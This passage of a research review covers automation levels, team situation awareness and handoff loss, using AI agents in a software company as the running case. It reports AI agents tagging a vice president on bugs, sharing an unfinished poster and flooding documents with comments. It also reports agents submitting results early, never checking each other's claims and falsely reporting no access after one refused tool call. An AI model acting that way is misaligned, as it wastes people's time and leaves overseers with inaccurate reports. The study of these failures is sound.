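| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The gain in routine performance is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the other effects is weaker, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.06 in tests for an effect in the predicted direction only.

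The trade-off looked sharper in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose the action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions if they may have to take over. But only two of the six experiments measured how people took over, so the −0.90 is little more than a reason to investigate further.

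Ranking also discards the size of an effect. An engineer who takes 5% longer to repair a failed release and one who takes five times as long would get the same rank, provided both differences were significant. When a small experiment fails to detect a real difference, the method records a tie. The software company can therefore use the meta-analysis to predict which way performance is likely to move, but not how many extra faults to expect.

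### Students and experts

Jamieson and Skraaning accept the findings for simple work. Their complaint is that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show no consistent benefit:

| Participants | Correlation of routine performance with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Military personnel working outside their expertise | −0.82 |
| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios | 0 |
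| Air traffic controllers | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | +1 |

These four average 0.05, compared with 0.66 for the 12 experiments on students that measured routine performance. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers also measured how people took over after a failure, and it counted as showing no effect.

Endsley objects that some of these experiments were very small. The one with the correlation of −0.82 had six participants, and the one with futuristic scenarios had three in each condition. She adds that both showed trends in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, though neither was statistically significant. The average of 0.05 is therefore poor evidence that experts are immune to the effect, though it does show that researchers knew little about experts in 2014.

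### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect of the degree of automation on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews of three used software that helps operators carry out written procedures. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedure.

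A crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the pressure relief system, which involved opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The software couldn't continue because the plant didn't meet the conditions for the next step, and the crew had to close a separate block valve. A disturbance such as a leak or a pump failure then activated the relief system again, and an automatic reactor shutdown later did the same. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. The faulty valve and the disturbance varied between runs.

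After each run, the operators rated how important certain process parameters had been. The researchers measured situation awareness by how closely these ratings agreed with those of experts. Agreement rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts, and this trend accounted for about 30% of the variation. Workload and the response to the stuck valve didn't change significantly, but the operators reported more trouble staying in the loop when the software did more.

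The study measured the response to the valve for the whole crew, so it had only eight such results per condition, while the awareness ratings came from individual operators. Crew results can fail to show a change in individual performance. Suppose more automation doubles each operator's chance of overlooking a stuck valve, from 10% to 20%. If three operators check independently, the chance that all of them overlook it rises from 0.1% to 0.8%, which nobody would notice in eight runs. If they all follow one screen and overlook the same things, the crew's chance rises from 10% to 20%, but eight runs would still produce only about one miss at the lower rate and one or two at the higher.

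The crew's result could therefore stay the same even if the software had a large effect on each operator. The study varied what the software did but not how crew members shared information, and it didn't test the same operators working alone, so it can't show whether the crews made up for extra lapses by their members or there were no extra lapses.

### Did the automation fail?

Wickens and colleagues questioned whether the study had tested their theory, because a valve failed while the procedure software kept working. They would have wanted the software to suddenly become unavailable or recommend a wrong step. A working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and more automation may then help more.

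Wickens and colleagues had four other objections. First, the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't reveal a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance when something goes wrong. Second, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Third, the researchers had given too little weight to the operators' own reports of being out of the loop. Fourth, eight crews might be too few to detect a difference. Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether the effect holds in real control rooms.

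Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). Their later paper, *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argues that definitions of failure can be too narrow or too broad to be useful, and reviews three aviation events that a narrow one would miss. They want researchers to look beyond isolated faults, such as a programming error or a loss of power. Automation can also work as designed but act on bad information from elsewhere, as when a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle on Turkish Airlines flight 1951 to cut power before the plane crashed in 2009. Its design may also not suit the people who use it, for instance because it has a mode they can't see.

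Endsley shared the other four objections but disagreed with Wickens on this one. She considered the stuck valve representative of many automation failures. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to widen the scope further, to systems of several people and several machines. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should instead specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it works as designed and an accident still follows.

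Whether the lumberjack effect applies to the software company's billing mistake depends on how "automation failure" is defined, because no agent broke down. If only breakdowns count, the theory makes no prediction about how the release engineer will cope. If wrong output from a chain of working agents also counts, the theory predicts that she will cope worse the more the agents do. The wider definition suits distributed functions better, but Jamieson and Skraaning recognize that if every bad outcome counts as an automation failure, researchers can no longer tell what they are testing.

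### Small samples and late questions

A crude test that only counts how many crews did worse with more automation illustrates the objection about sample size. With eight crews, all eight would have to do worse for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If automation really made four crews in five do worse, that would happen only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning used finer measurements, and they later added two scenarios from the same series of experiments. The effects on response time and task performance were still far from significant (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They estimated the power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting a real effect, at 94%. Power depends on the effect size assumed, so they could still have missed a small effect, but the reanalysis answers much of the objection.

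Endsley also argued that after the first stuck valve, the crews would hardly have been surprised by the next. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that they had randomized the order of the conditions, and that the crews hadn't simply learned the answer. Some crews found the block valve solution late, and some never solved the scenario. Randomizing keeps the order from favouring one condition, but it doesn't make a fourth stuck valve unexpected, and the lumberjack effect is largely about rare failures that catch people off guard.

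A more serious weakness is that operators gave their awareness ratings after the run, and may have worked out which parameters mattered only near the end. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions disturbs the work, and that their operators had to deal with the faulty valve throughout the run. That is a fair reason for choosing the method, but we still don't know what the operators understood when the valve first stuck.

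Some criticisms of the study were weaker. Endsley doubted that awareness rose, because the confidence intervals for the four conditions overlapped. But those intervals include differences between participants, which drop out when researchers compare the same participants across conditions. She also suggested that a rise in awareness would be consistent with the lumberjack effect, since people without competing tasks can use the attention that automation frees. Jamieson and Skraaning deny that their operators lacked competing tasks. They also object that the model, as published, makes general predictions, and that its defenders can't save it by adding conditions afterwards. They are right about this, because if awareness may either rise or fall, the model's defenders have to state beforehand when each will happen.

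Endsley's best evidence comes from outside the laboratory. She cites a list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and classifies the crew as out of the loop or lacking situation awareness in 58% of them. Experienced crews clearly lose track of what their automation is doing. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights that automation made safer, so it can't show that the risk rises with the degree of automation.

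Other studies don't settle the matter. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also studied a complex control setting rather than simple laboratory tasks. Perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, during both normal and disrupted periods, and performance varied least between participants at the highest level. This supports the claim about workload, but a disruption isn't necessarily a failure of the automation, as the argument over the valve showed. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier driving studies found worse mental workload with partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

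### An experiment with teams

For one person with a fairly simple task, more automation probably improves routine work but makes it harder for that person to take over when the automation fails. For expert crews, there is too little evidence to confirm this or rule it out. The software company could reasonably treat the meta-analysis as a warning and test how its release engineer copes when the reviewing agent is wrong. It couldn't use the correlations to estimate how many faults a team of engineers and agents will miss, because neither the meta-analysis nor the nuclear study compared ways of sharing information within a team.

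An experiment could make that comparison. Software engineers would review a series of changes that an AI agent has already checked, at one of two levels. Either a change waits for approval (level 5), or it goes live unless someone objects in time (level 6). At each level, the engineers would work in one of three arrangements:

| Arrangement | If the level is enough to predict the result | If the arrangement also matters |
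|---|---|---|
| One engineer alone | More faults go live at level 6 | More faults go live at level 6 |
| Three engineers, each with a separate source of information | About the same increase | A smaller increase, because they catch each other's lapses |
| Three engineers who read the same summary by the agent | About the same increase | Little or no increase, because most faults already go live at level 5 |

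After many sound changes, the agent would approve one that rests on a false assumption about customers, so the agent itself would be wrong, as Wickens and colleagues require. The researchers would measure speed and accuracy on the sound changes. Before the effects of the faulty change appear, they would ask each engineer what it assumes. They would record what each engineer noticed as well as what the team did, and publish their predictions in advance. Each engineer would take part only once, so the fault comes as a surprise.

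This would take far more than eight teams. Suppose that moving from level 5 to level 6 raises the share of missed faults from 20% to 60% in one arrangement and leaves it at 60% in another. An 80% chance of detecting that contrast would take roughly 44 runs in each of the six conditions, or 264 runs with 616 engineers. A contrast half as large would need about four times as many runs.

In 2018 Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that human factors researchers would ever have the resources to collect the performance data that levels of automation require. They may be right about nuclear plants, where every run takes a licensed crew and a full simulator. Software takes fewer resources to study. A company that already introduces faulty changes to test its checks could use some of them for such an experiment, and several companies could pool their results.

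## What happens to shared awareness when an AI agent joins a team?

Team situation awareness is the knowledge of the current situation that a team needs for its work. An experiment that compares ways of sharing information has to measure what each team knows, but researchers disagree about what to measure. For example, one engineer may know a fact that her colleague needs but lacks, or a database may contain a fact that nobody has read. There are at least four theories about where to look for team situation awareness or the knowledge behind it, and they differ more when one team member is an AI agent.

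### Four ways to measure what a team knows

Endsley's definition, which the National Academies adopt, says that a team has good awareness if every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. If the release engineer needs to know about a customer's second address and doesn't, the team falls short even if the product manager knows about it. Members need to share awareness only where their responsibilities overlap. A researcher can measure team awareness by listing what each role has to know, then interrupting the work to question each person.

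Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and other psychologists studied longer-lasting knowledge. A shared mental model is a set of matching or compatible beliefs about the task, the equipment and each other's roles, which helps team members anticipate each other without much discussion. Researchers can measure it by asking each member how closely pairs of terms, such as "altitude" and "focus", are related, and turning the answers into a network of linked terms. If two members' networks contain 16 different links between them and 8 of these appear in both, the similarity is 50%. Members can agree and still be wrong, so researchers also compare each network with a reference network.

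Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues argue that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and equipment, an idea close to Hutchins's. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, team members can see a situation differently as long as their views are compatible, and an instrument can hold information for them. Researchers who use the theory map what information the work required, who or what had it, and how it reached whoever needed it.

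Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who has run team experiments since the 1990s, developed a theory of interactive team cognition that treats a team's communication and coordination as its thinking. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) argue in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* that a team with well-distributed knowledge will still probably fail if its members don't coordinate. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) defines team situation awareness as getting the right information from the right person in time to overcome an unexpected event. Researchers measure it by changing something during the work and recording how the team responds.

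The theories would judge the software company differently in these three situations:

| Situation | Endsley | Shared mental models | Distributed awareness | Interactive team cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows that a customer has two addresses, but the deployment tool checks the records and blocks the release | Poor for anyone whose role requires the fact | Unaffected | Good | Good, if the team corrects the code in time |
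| Everyone believes that each customer has one address, and one customer has two | Poor | Very similar, but inaccurate | Poor | Poor, if nobody reacts when the customer complains |
| Everyone understands the work, but the product manager passes on news of a second address a day late | Good before the news, poor during the delay | Good | Poor during the delay | Poor |

The theories partly overlap. The National Academies' committee lists shared mental models among the things that help a team build awareness. It also considers these models harder to measure objectively than awareness.

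### A software pilot in a team of three

The best-known experiments on this problem predate today's language models. Cooke and her colleagues used a simulated ground station for a drone. The navigator planned the route and set limits on speed and altitude, the pilot flew the drone, and the photographer took pictures of 11 or 12 targets per mission. The three teammates communicated only by text chat. For each target, the navigator had to send the pilot information, the pilot and the photographer had to agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

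Thirty teams of three each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. In ten teams, the pilot was a US Air Force Research Laboratory program built on ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking. The program had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words but misinterpreted some ordinary messages, so its human teammates received a template for writing to it. Another ten teams had a novice pilot. In the last ten, the pilot was a trained experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. The other two members of every team were novices, which brought the number of participants to 70, not counting the experimenter.

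The first three scores below have a maximum of 1,000, and the others are averages.

| | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Trained experimenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Quality of teamwork, rated from 1 to 5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
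| Questions about others' status, last mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |

The software pilot flew worse than the novices, but its teams scored no worse on missions, and their slight lead could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) draw the same conclusion in the peer-reviewed account, *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*. But teams with the software pilot handled each target less efficiently, and their mission scores were lower on the last mission than on the first. Only the experimenter's teams improved. Cooke and colleagues think that a pilot who exchanges information at the right time trains the other two without any formal instruction.

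The researchers distinguish pushing information, which means passing it on before anyone asks, from pulling it, which means asking for it. Pushing suggests that someone has anticipated what a teammate will need. In both kinds of all-human team, members asked fewer questions about one another's status as they gained experience, but in teams with the software pilot the number stayed about the same. Cooke and colleagues describe the software pilot's teams as pulling more than they pushed. These teams repeated requests more often than the all-human teams but, by the counts in the table, asked fewer questions about status. They therefore exchanged less information of both kinds, and their exchanges didn't improve with experience.

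The researchers also introduced "roadblocks", such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of overcoming one were about four times as high for the experimenter's teams as for the novices' teams. The software pilot's teams overcame fewer than the novices' teams, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a later review, reports more firmly that teams with an artificial member score lower on coordinated awareness. The roadblock results support this when the software pilot's teams are compared with the experimenter's teams, but not when they are compared with the novices'.

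### Rigid teams, and silent ones

*Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) compares how stable coordination was in the three kinds of team. Coordination was rigid in teams with the software pilot and unstable in novice teams. The experimenter's teams fell in between, or were "metastable", and performed best.

One measure of rigidity in these studies is determinism. Researchers record who sends a message in each minute of a mission and look for pairs of minutes in which all three members behaved the same way, each either writing both times or staying silent both times. They then work out what share of these matches belongs to a longer repeated sequence:

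determinism = matches in repeated sequences / all matches

Determinism is the percentage of matching pairs of minutes that are part of longer sequences. In published examples with one team of each kind, it was 52% with the software pilot, 47% with the experimenter and 34% with a novice.

A high value can come from a fixed routine or from silence. In the software pilot's example, it tended to reflect periods when nobody wrote anything. The experimenter's teams also had the best pilot, so the experiment can't show that moderate flexibility made them successful.

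*Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming* (Grimm et al., 2018) compared how the same three kinds of team reorganized when conditions changed. The software pilot's teams changed little in how they communicated, used the controls and flew the drone. The novices' teams changed how they used the controls and flew, but communicated in much the same way, and they adapted to fewer roadblocks. The experimenter's teams changed all three. With only ten teams of each kind, the results tentatively suggest that flying differently isn't enough if the team keeps communicating in the same way.

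### What a level would have recorded

Replacing a human pilot with a program raises the level of automation for flying. That level can reflect whether the program reports its own actions, but not whether it passes on information that a teammate will soon need. A program that tells the photographer about a difficult target in advance could have the same level as one that waits to be asked.

The two groups of teams with human pilots show this even more clearly. Neither group automated the pilot's job, so an automation scale puts both at the same level. Yet their mission scores differed by 149 points, more than three times the gap between the novices' teams and the software pilot's. Better flying probably explains some of that difference, and it is fair to object that the scale was never meant to rate a pilot's skill. But someone who chose a pilot by level alone would miss the largest difference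 in the experiment.

Testing the program without human teammates would also have been misleading. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 on its own task, well above the novices' average, but with human teammates it scored 608. Technical faults contributed to the drop, since the program stopped interacting with its team in four missions and the researchers had to estimate those scores. The tests and the experiment may also have differed in other ways. The results show that an agent's good score with one set of partners may not carry over to another, even on its own task, but given these problems they don't show that an excellent pilot can ruin a team's coordination.

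### Language-model agents in working teams

Language models have largely solved the software pilot's problem with ordinary messages. An agent can now follow a team's chat, documents and bug reports and write to anyone it likes. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) studied such an agent in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Over five months, people and the agent exchanged more than 41,000 conversational turns, including over 11,000 responses from the agent. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams. The agent's developers are among the co-authors, but a separate group of researchers chose the participants and analysed the interviews.

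The agent, which could act without a request, pushed plenty of information by filing bugs, scheduling meetings, summarizing discussions and commenting on documents. One participant called it a "lifesaver", but others ignored it or spent time correcting it. When two people were dominating a channel with 1,500 members, it helpfully suggested that they continue in a side thread. But it also tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs and posted a link to an unfinished poster that its owner wasn't ready to show. In another team, it added many comments about contradictions between documents. Most of these contradictions were just differences between older and newer versions, and several developers lost time reading the comments the next morning.

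The drone researchers treated more frequent pushing of information as a sign of better teamwork, and *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, likewise takes it as evidence that a team anticipates its members' needs. The new agent would look like an excellent team member by a simple count of unrequested messages, but under Endsley's definition it wasn't always one, because the vice president's role didn't require the details of 16 bugs.

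The levels also don't account for the time a team spends reading an agent's comments. The agent acted and people then received a notification, which corresponds to level 7. Informing "the human" counts as harmless on the scale, but if an agent leaves 30 comments overnight and two developers spend three minutes on each, the team spends three hours on them, whether or not any comment is useful.

The agent may need information that most of the team shouldn't have, so more sharing isn't always better. The developers had prevented the agent from using private conversations when it wrote in a group chat. One participant found this limiting, because a human project manager can act on something she heard in private without repeating it. Another worried that what the agent learned in a group of 20 people might reach a group of 1,500. Endsley's and Stanton's theories both allow for such differences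 in what team members know, but a measure that simply rewarded overlap would not.

These interviews show what can go wrong, but not how often. Eight of the 17 participants had used the agent for a month or less, and the study had no comparison teams without it. Earlier experiments don't fill the gap because, according to Qadri and colleagues, they overwhelmingly use chatbots with one user, people pretending to be an AI, or video game bots, often with groups of strangers who meet only for the study. Controlled studies that compare established teams with and without a language-model agent, and measure what each member knows, are still hard to find.

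One obstacle to measuring shared awareness, as in the nuclear simulator, is that questioning people disturbs their work. *Are you with me?* (2026) instead uses a language model to search a team's conversation for signs of mismatched mental models. It tests this method on two teams doing a target identification task. The team with more mismatches scored 5 out of 19 points, and the other scored 8. The paper presents this as a strong correlation, but with only two teams, the expected order would appear half the time by chance. The method could be useful for software teams, which already keep their messages, once someone has tested it on many more teams.

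### Can an agent share a mental model?

Even in people, researchers infer a shared mental model from answers and behaviour rather than observing it directly. If the reviewing agent and the release engineer agree on what makes a change risky, who handles which problem and what each will do next, the agent arguably passes the same test a human colleague would. The National Academies' committee takes a similarly practical view, suggesting that an AI system may need to keep track of the work, its teammates and its own limits. It adds that tracking its own limits doesn't imply consciousness.

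*Communication to Completion* (2025) proposes a number for shared awareness, the Alignment Factor, as a stand-in for a shared mental model among language-model agents. In the framework, communication updates the factor, and a higher factor makes the agents work more efficiently. Because the framework assumes that link, a simulation run on it can't provide independent evidence that better-aligned agents coordinate better.

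The main argument against saying that an agent shares a mental model with its team is that its answers may not guide its actions. A language model can explain correctly that vice presidents don't usually fix bugs, and then tag one on a bug. The committee also expects people and AI systems to get their information from different sources and interpret it differently, so agreement on a questionnaire may not last when the situation changes.

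The software company could test this with ten pieces of news, such as a customer adding a second address. It would first ask the reviewing agent who needs to hear each one, then later watch what the agent does when the same kinds of news come up during ordinary work. Suppose the agent names the right person for nine of the ten but informs the right person in time for only five. The questionnaire would suggest an almost complete mental model, while Cooke's approach would show that half of the news didn't arrive in time. People also fail to act on what they know, but researchers have studied for decades how human teams' awareness relates to their performance. For language-model agents, the company should trust the test done during ordinary work over the questionnaire.

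### Whether to call it a teammate

Calling an AI agent a "teammate" can set a useful standard. Cooke and colleagues wanted to find out how well the software pilot worked as a member of a team, rather than as a supervised machine, so they looked at whether it anticipated what the others needed. A test of its flying alone would have missed this. Researchers who defend the word usually expect the machine and its human colleagues to depend on each other, and the machine to support the team's goals.

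Many studies don't meet that standard. Qadri and colleagues cite Hughes and Habli's review of 53 experiments, which found that nearly half of the research on AI teammates paired one person with an assistant that acted only on command. Hughes and Habli also ask whether using a concept made for human teams causes confusion. Another review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate and often find working with it less meaningful than working with a person. The people Qadri and colleagues interviewed also disagreed about whether an agent is a teammate. One team gave its agent a name and female pronouns, while a member of another said, "My teammates are humans." A third participant said that a relationship with an agent has no real stakes because it can't reject anyone.

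Being told that a teammate is a program may also change how people behave. In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, 20 teams of three people flew the same simulated drone, and the researchers told half of the teams that their human pilot was a program. Those teams rated the pilot as a better team member and were keener to work with the same pilot again. They also made more suggestions, 696 compared with 511, although this difference wasn't statistically clear. The similarity of the members' knowledge networks didn't differ significantly either, but the researchers had to discard some of the ratings used for this measure because the list of terms contained a mistake. In the misinformed teams, 90% of the navigators and photographers later said they had suspected that the pilot was human, although the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

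A company can avoid calling an agent a "teammate" and still require it to pass on what its colleagues need. If the company does use the word, it should check what people take it to mean. A release engineer who thinks of the reviewing agent as a teammate may expect it to warn her when a customer's records contradict the plan. She may then take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong, even if no one has tested whether the agent gives such warnings.

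## How much is lost at handoffs, and can a level show it?

A reviewing agent may not mention a second billing address because nobody told it about the address. The product manager may have left it out of her request, or the planning agent may have left it out of the plan. The release engineer therefore depends on every earlier handoff for what she learns.

### What a handoff has to carry

The software company's release engineer has to give the on-call engineer at least five things:

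| What to pass on | Example from the invoice feature |
|---|---|
| State | The feature is live for a tenth of the customers |
| Intent | Each invoice should go to the address the customer chose |
| Open problems | One test failed, and the reviewing agent dismissed the failure |
| Uncertainty | Nobody has confirmed that every customer has a single billing address |
| Responsibility | The on-call engineer may withdraw the feature, and the product manager decides when it returns |

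Uncertainty and responsibility are easy to leave out of a handoff, because a message can look complete without them. "Each customer has one billing address" reads like a fact, whether or not anyone has checked it.

The difficulty also depends on who hands work to whom. At a shift change, the sender goes home and may be asleep when the receiver discovers a gap. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, a doctor who takes over at night also has more patients, most of them unfamiliar, and less supervision. Between teams, the sender usually remains available, but each team may assume the other is handling a problem, as the AWACS controllers did over Iraq. A person who gives work to a machine may leave out what any colleague would know, and the machine may guess instead of asking. Two agents can exchange far more text than two people can, but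 the receiving agent still has to work out which parts matter.

### Why a chain can't add what it has lost

Let *X* be the original situation, *Y* a message about it, and *Z* a second message whose writer has seen only *Y*. Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another by their mutual information, *I*, which is zero if knowing one doesn't help anyone predict the other. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality,

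*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Suppose the product manager's request would read the same whether or not some customers have two addresses. Then nobody working only from that request can find out whether any do, however capable they are. A receiver may interpret a message better than its sender did, but can't recover a distinction the message doesn't contain. The theorem limits how much information a summary can keep, but a summary can still be more useful than the original. Two lines may help a tired engineer more than a 50-page log.

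The invoice feature goes through five handoffs, from the product manager to the planning agent, a coding agent, the reviewing agent, the release engineer and finally the on-call engineer. If each handoff keeps 90% of the relevant items, about 59% (0.9⁵) reach the on-call engineer and 41% are lost, even though every sender did fairly well.

A shared record reduces the loss, because the on-call engineer can read the original request rather than rely only on the fifth retelling. If she takes in 90% of it, and what she misses is unrelated to what the chain lost, 0.1 × 0.41 ≈ 4% of the items remain unknown to her. Without a record, she can phone the product manager. If the call recovers half of the items the chain lost, she has about 80% of the total.

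Both remedies require her to suspect that something is missing, and a shared record can be out of date. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) describe an order system that uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for orders that nobody paid for in time. The company then adds "expired" for the unpaid orders. If the agent changing the company's servers and the agent changing the software that customers use rely on different versions of these definitions, each can write correct code that fails when combined with the other's.

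### The missing valve on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, traced the first explosion to a leak of condensate, a light liquid that forms from natural gas. Two pumps, A and B, pushed this liquid into the pipeline to shore.

The day shift had shut down pump A for planned maintenance. Contractors had also removed its pressure safety valve for testing. They couldn't put the valve back that evening, so they covered the open pipe with a metal plate called a blind flange, which Cullen concluded was not leak-tight.

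The platform controlled such work with written permits. One permit covered the pump maintenance and another covered the valve, but neither referred to the other. The contractors suspended the valve work around the time of the shift change, and staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, away from the control room. The day shift didn't mention the missing valve at handover.

At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped and wouldn't restart. The night shift knew that pump A was off for maintenance that hadn't begun, so they prepared to use pump A. Cullen concluded that they didn't know about the valve and would not have tried to start the pump if they had. Condensate escaped at the flange, and the first explosion followed at about 10 p.m. Cullen had to infer parts of this sequence because some of the operators involved had died.

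The information the night shift needed was in a permit in another room on the platform. The workers probably had no reason to look for it, because the maintenance permit seemed to explain why the pump was off. A better handover could have prevented the first explosion, but other failings made the disaster deadlier. For example, staff had set the fire pumps to manual start, and two connected platforms kept producing after the fire began.

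As with the shootdown over Iraq, a level of automation couldn't have shown what the people making the decision didn't know.

### A handoff routine in nine hospitals

One disaster can't show how often poor handoffs cause harm. In *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014), Amy Starmer and colleagues studied this by introducing a routine called I-PASS for doctors in training at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness, and synthesis by the receiver (*I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*). In the last step, the receiving doctor restates what she has heard, much as the recorder on a navy ship repeats each bearing aloud.

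Starmer and colleagues compared six months before the change with six months after it, covering 10,740 admissions in total:

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from medical care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from medical care that nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, so the improvement didn't come from longer handoffs.

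The study had no comparison hospitals, so errors may have fallen for some other reason. The rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were just healthier, but other improvements in care could also have reduced preventable harm. The hospitals introduced training, observation and a publicity campaign along with the routine, so nobody can say how much the five headings contributed. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant fall in errors.

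Later studies measured the quality of handoffs more successfully than their effect on patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found clear improvement in eight of nine quality measures across 705 handoffs, but no significant difference in outcomes such as 30-day readmission. Staff may also stop following the routine. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors.

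### What went wrong in 1,642 runs of agent teams

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, looked for similar problems in teams of language-model agents. These teams failed at 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, depending on the system. Six experts read 150 records of the agents' work, averaging over 15,000 lines each, and named the failures they saw without a prepared list. Three annotators then labelled 15 records separately and revised the definitions until their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's o1 model used the resulting list of 14 failure types to label 1,642 runs of seven systems. Its agreement with the human experts was lower, at 0.77.

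| Category | Share of all failures found | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Checking and finishing | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) |

Lost information makes up a fairly small part of the total. Forgotten context, restarted conversations, ignored messages and withheld information together account for about 8%, or 15% if cases where an agent guessed instead of asking are included. Poor or missing checks account for 17%.

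These shares are easy to overstate. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) attributes the whole failure rate to misalignment between agents, lost context and broken verification, which leaves out most of the largest category. But the labels may understate the role of handoffs. If an agent loses a fact and a later check misses the mistake, both failures contributed to the result. Cemri and colleagues warn that missing information can look the same whether one agent withheld it, another ignored it or the system dropped it.

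In one run, an agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to its supervising agent, which didn't request it, and the logins kept failing. In another, a system called ChatDev produced a chess program that didn't work properly but passed review because the review didn't test it against the rules of chess. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6%.

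### Later tests with 2026 models

Cemri and colleagues studied runs that used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organization and had files that the others couldn't see.

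The agent in charge often contacted another agent only if the task specified what that agent had. In one antitrust case, it wrote that an expert's report was "not provided", although an agent on its contact list had it. Agents in charge also submitted results before the others had replied, and did so more often in larger teams.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, though some agents repeated calculations. In one run, an agent that could reach the web tried its built-in browsing tool and was refused. It told the agent in charge that it had no access, without trying another route, and the team failed. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a forecasting pipeline, whose later stages settled on a confident probability without checking whether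 the earlier evidence was substantive. These findings show that such failures persist in newer models, but not how common they are.

Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss at handoffs using 56 small text games with hidden rules. A model that knew nothing about a game almost never won, but it won about 96% of the time when given a 300-character statement of the rules. Liu had a chain of eight agents play one round each, with each leaving a note of at most 300 characters for the next, and compared them with a single agent that played all eight rounds. All six models tested did worse in the chain, losing 19% to 48% of what the single agent gained from experience.

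Liu then changed one condition at a time. The scores below are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where it lost most, averaged over the last four rounds, with a maximum of 5:

| What each new agent receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the record of every earlier round | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| No handoff: one agent plays every round | 4.24 |

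Replacing the agent did not lower the score. Condensing the full record into one note lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82.

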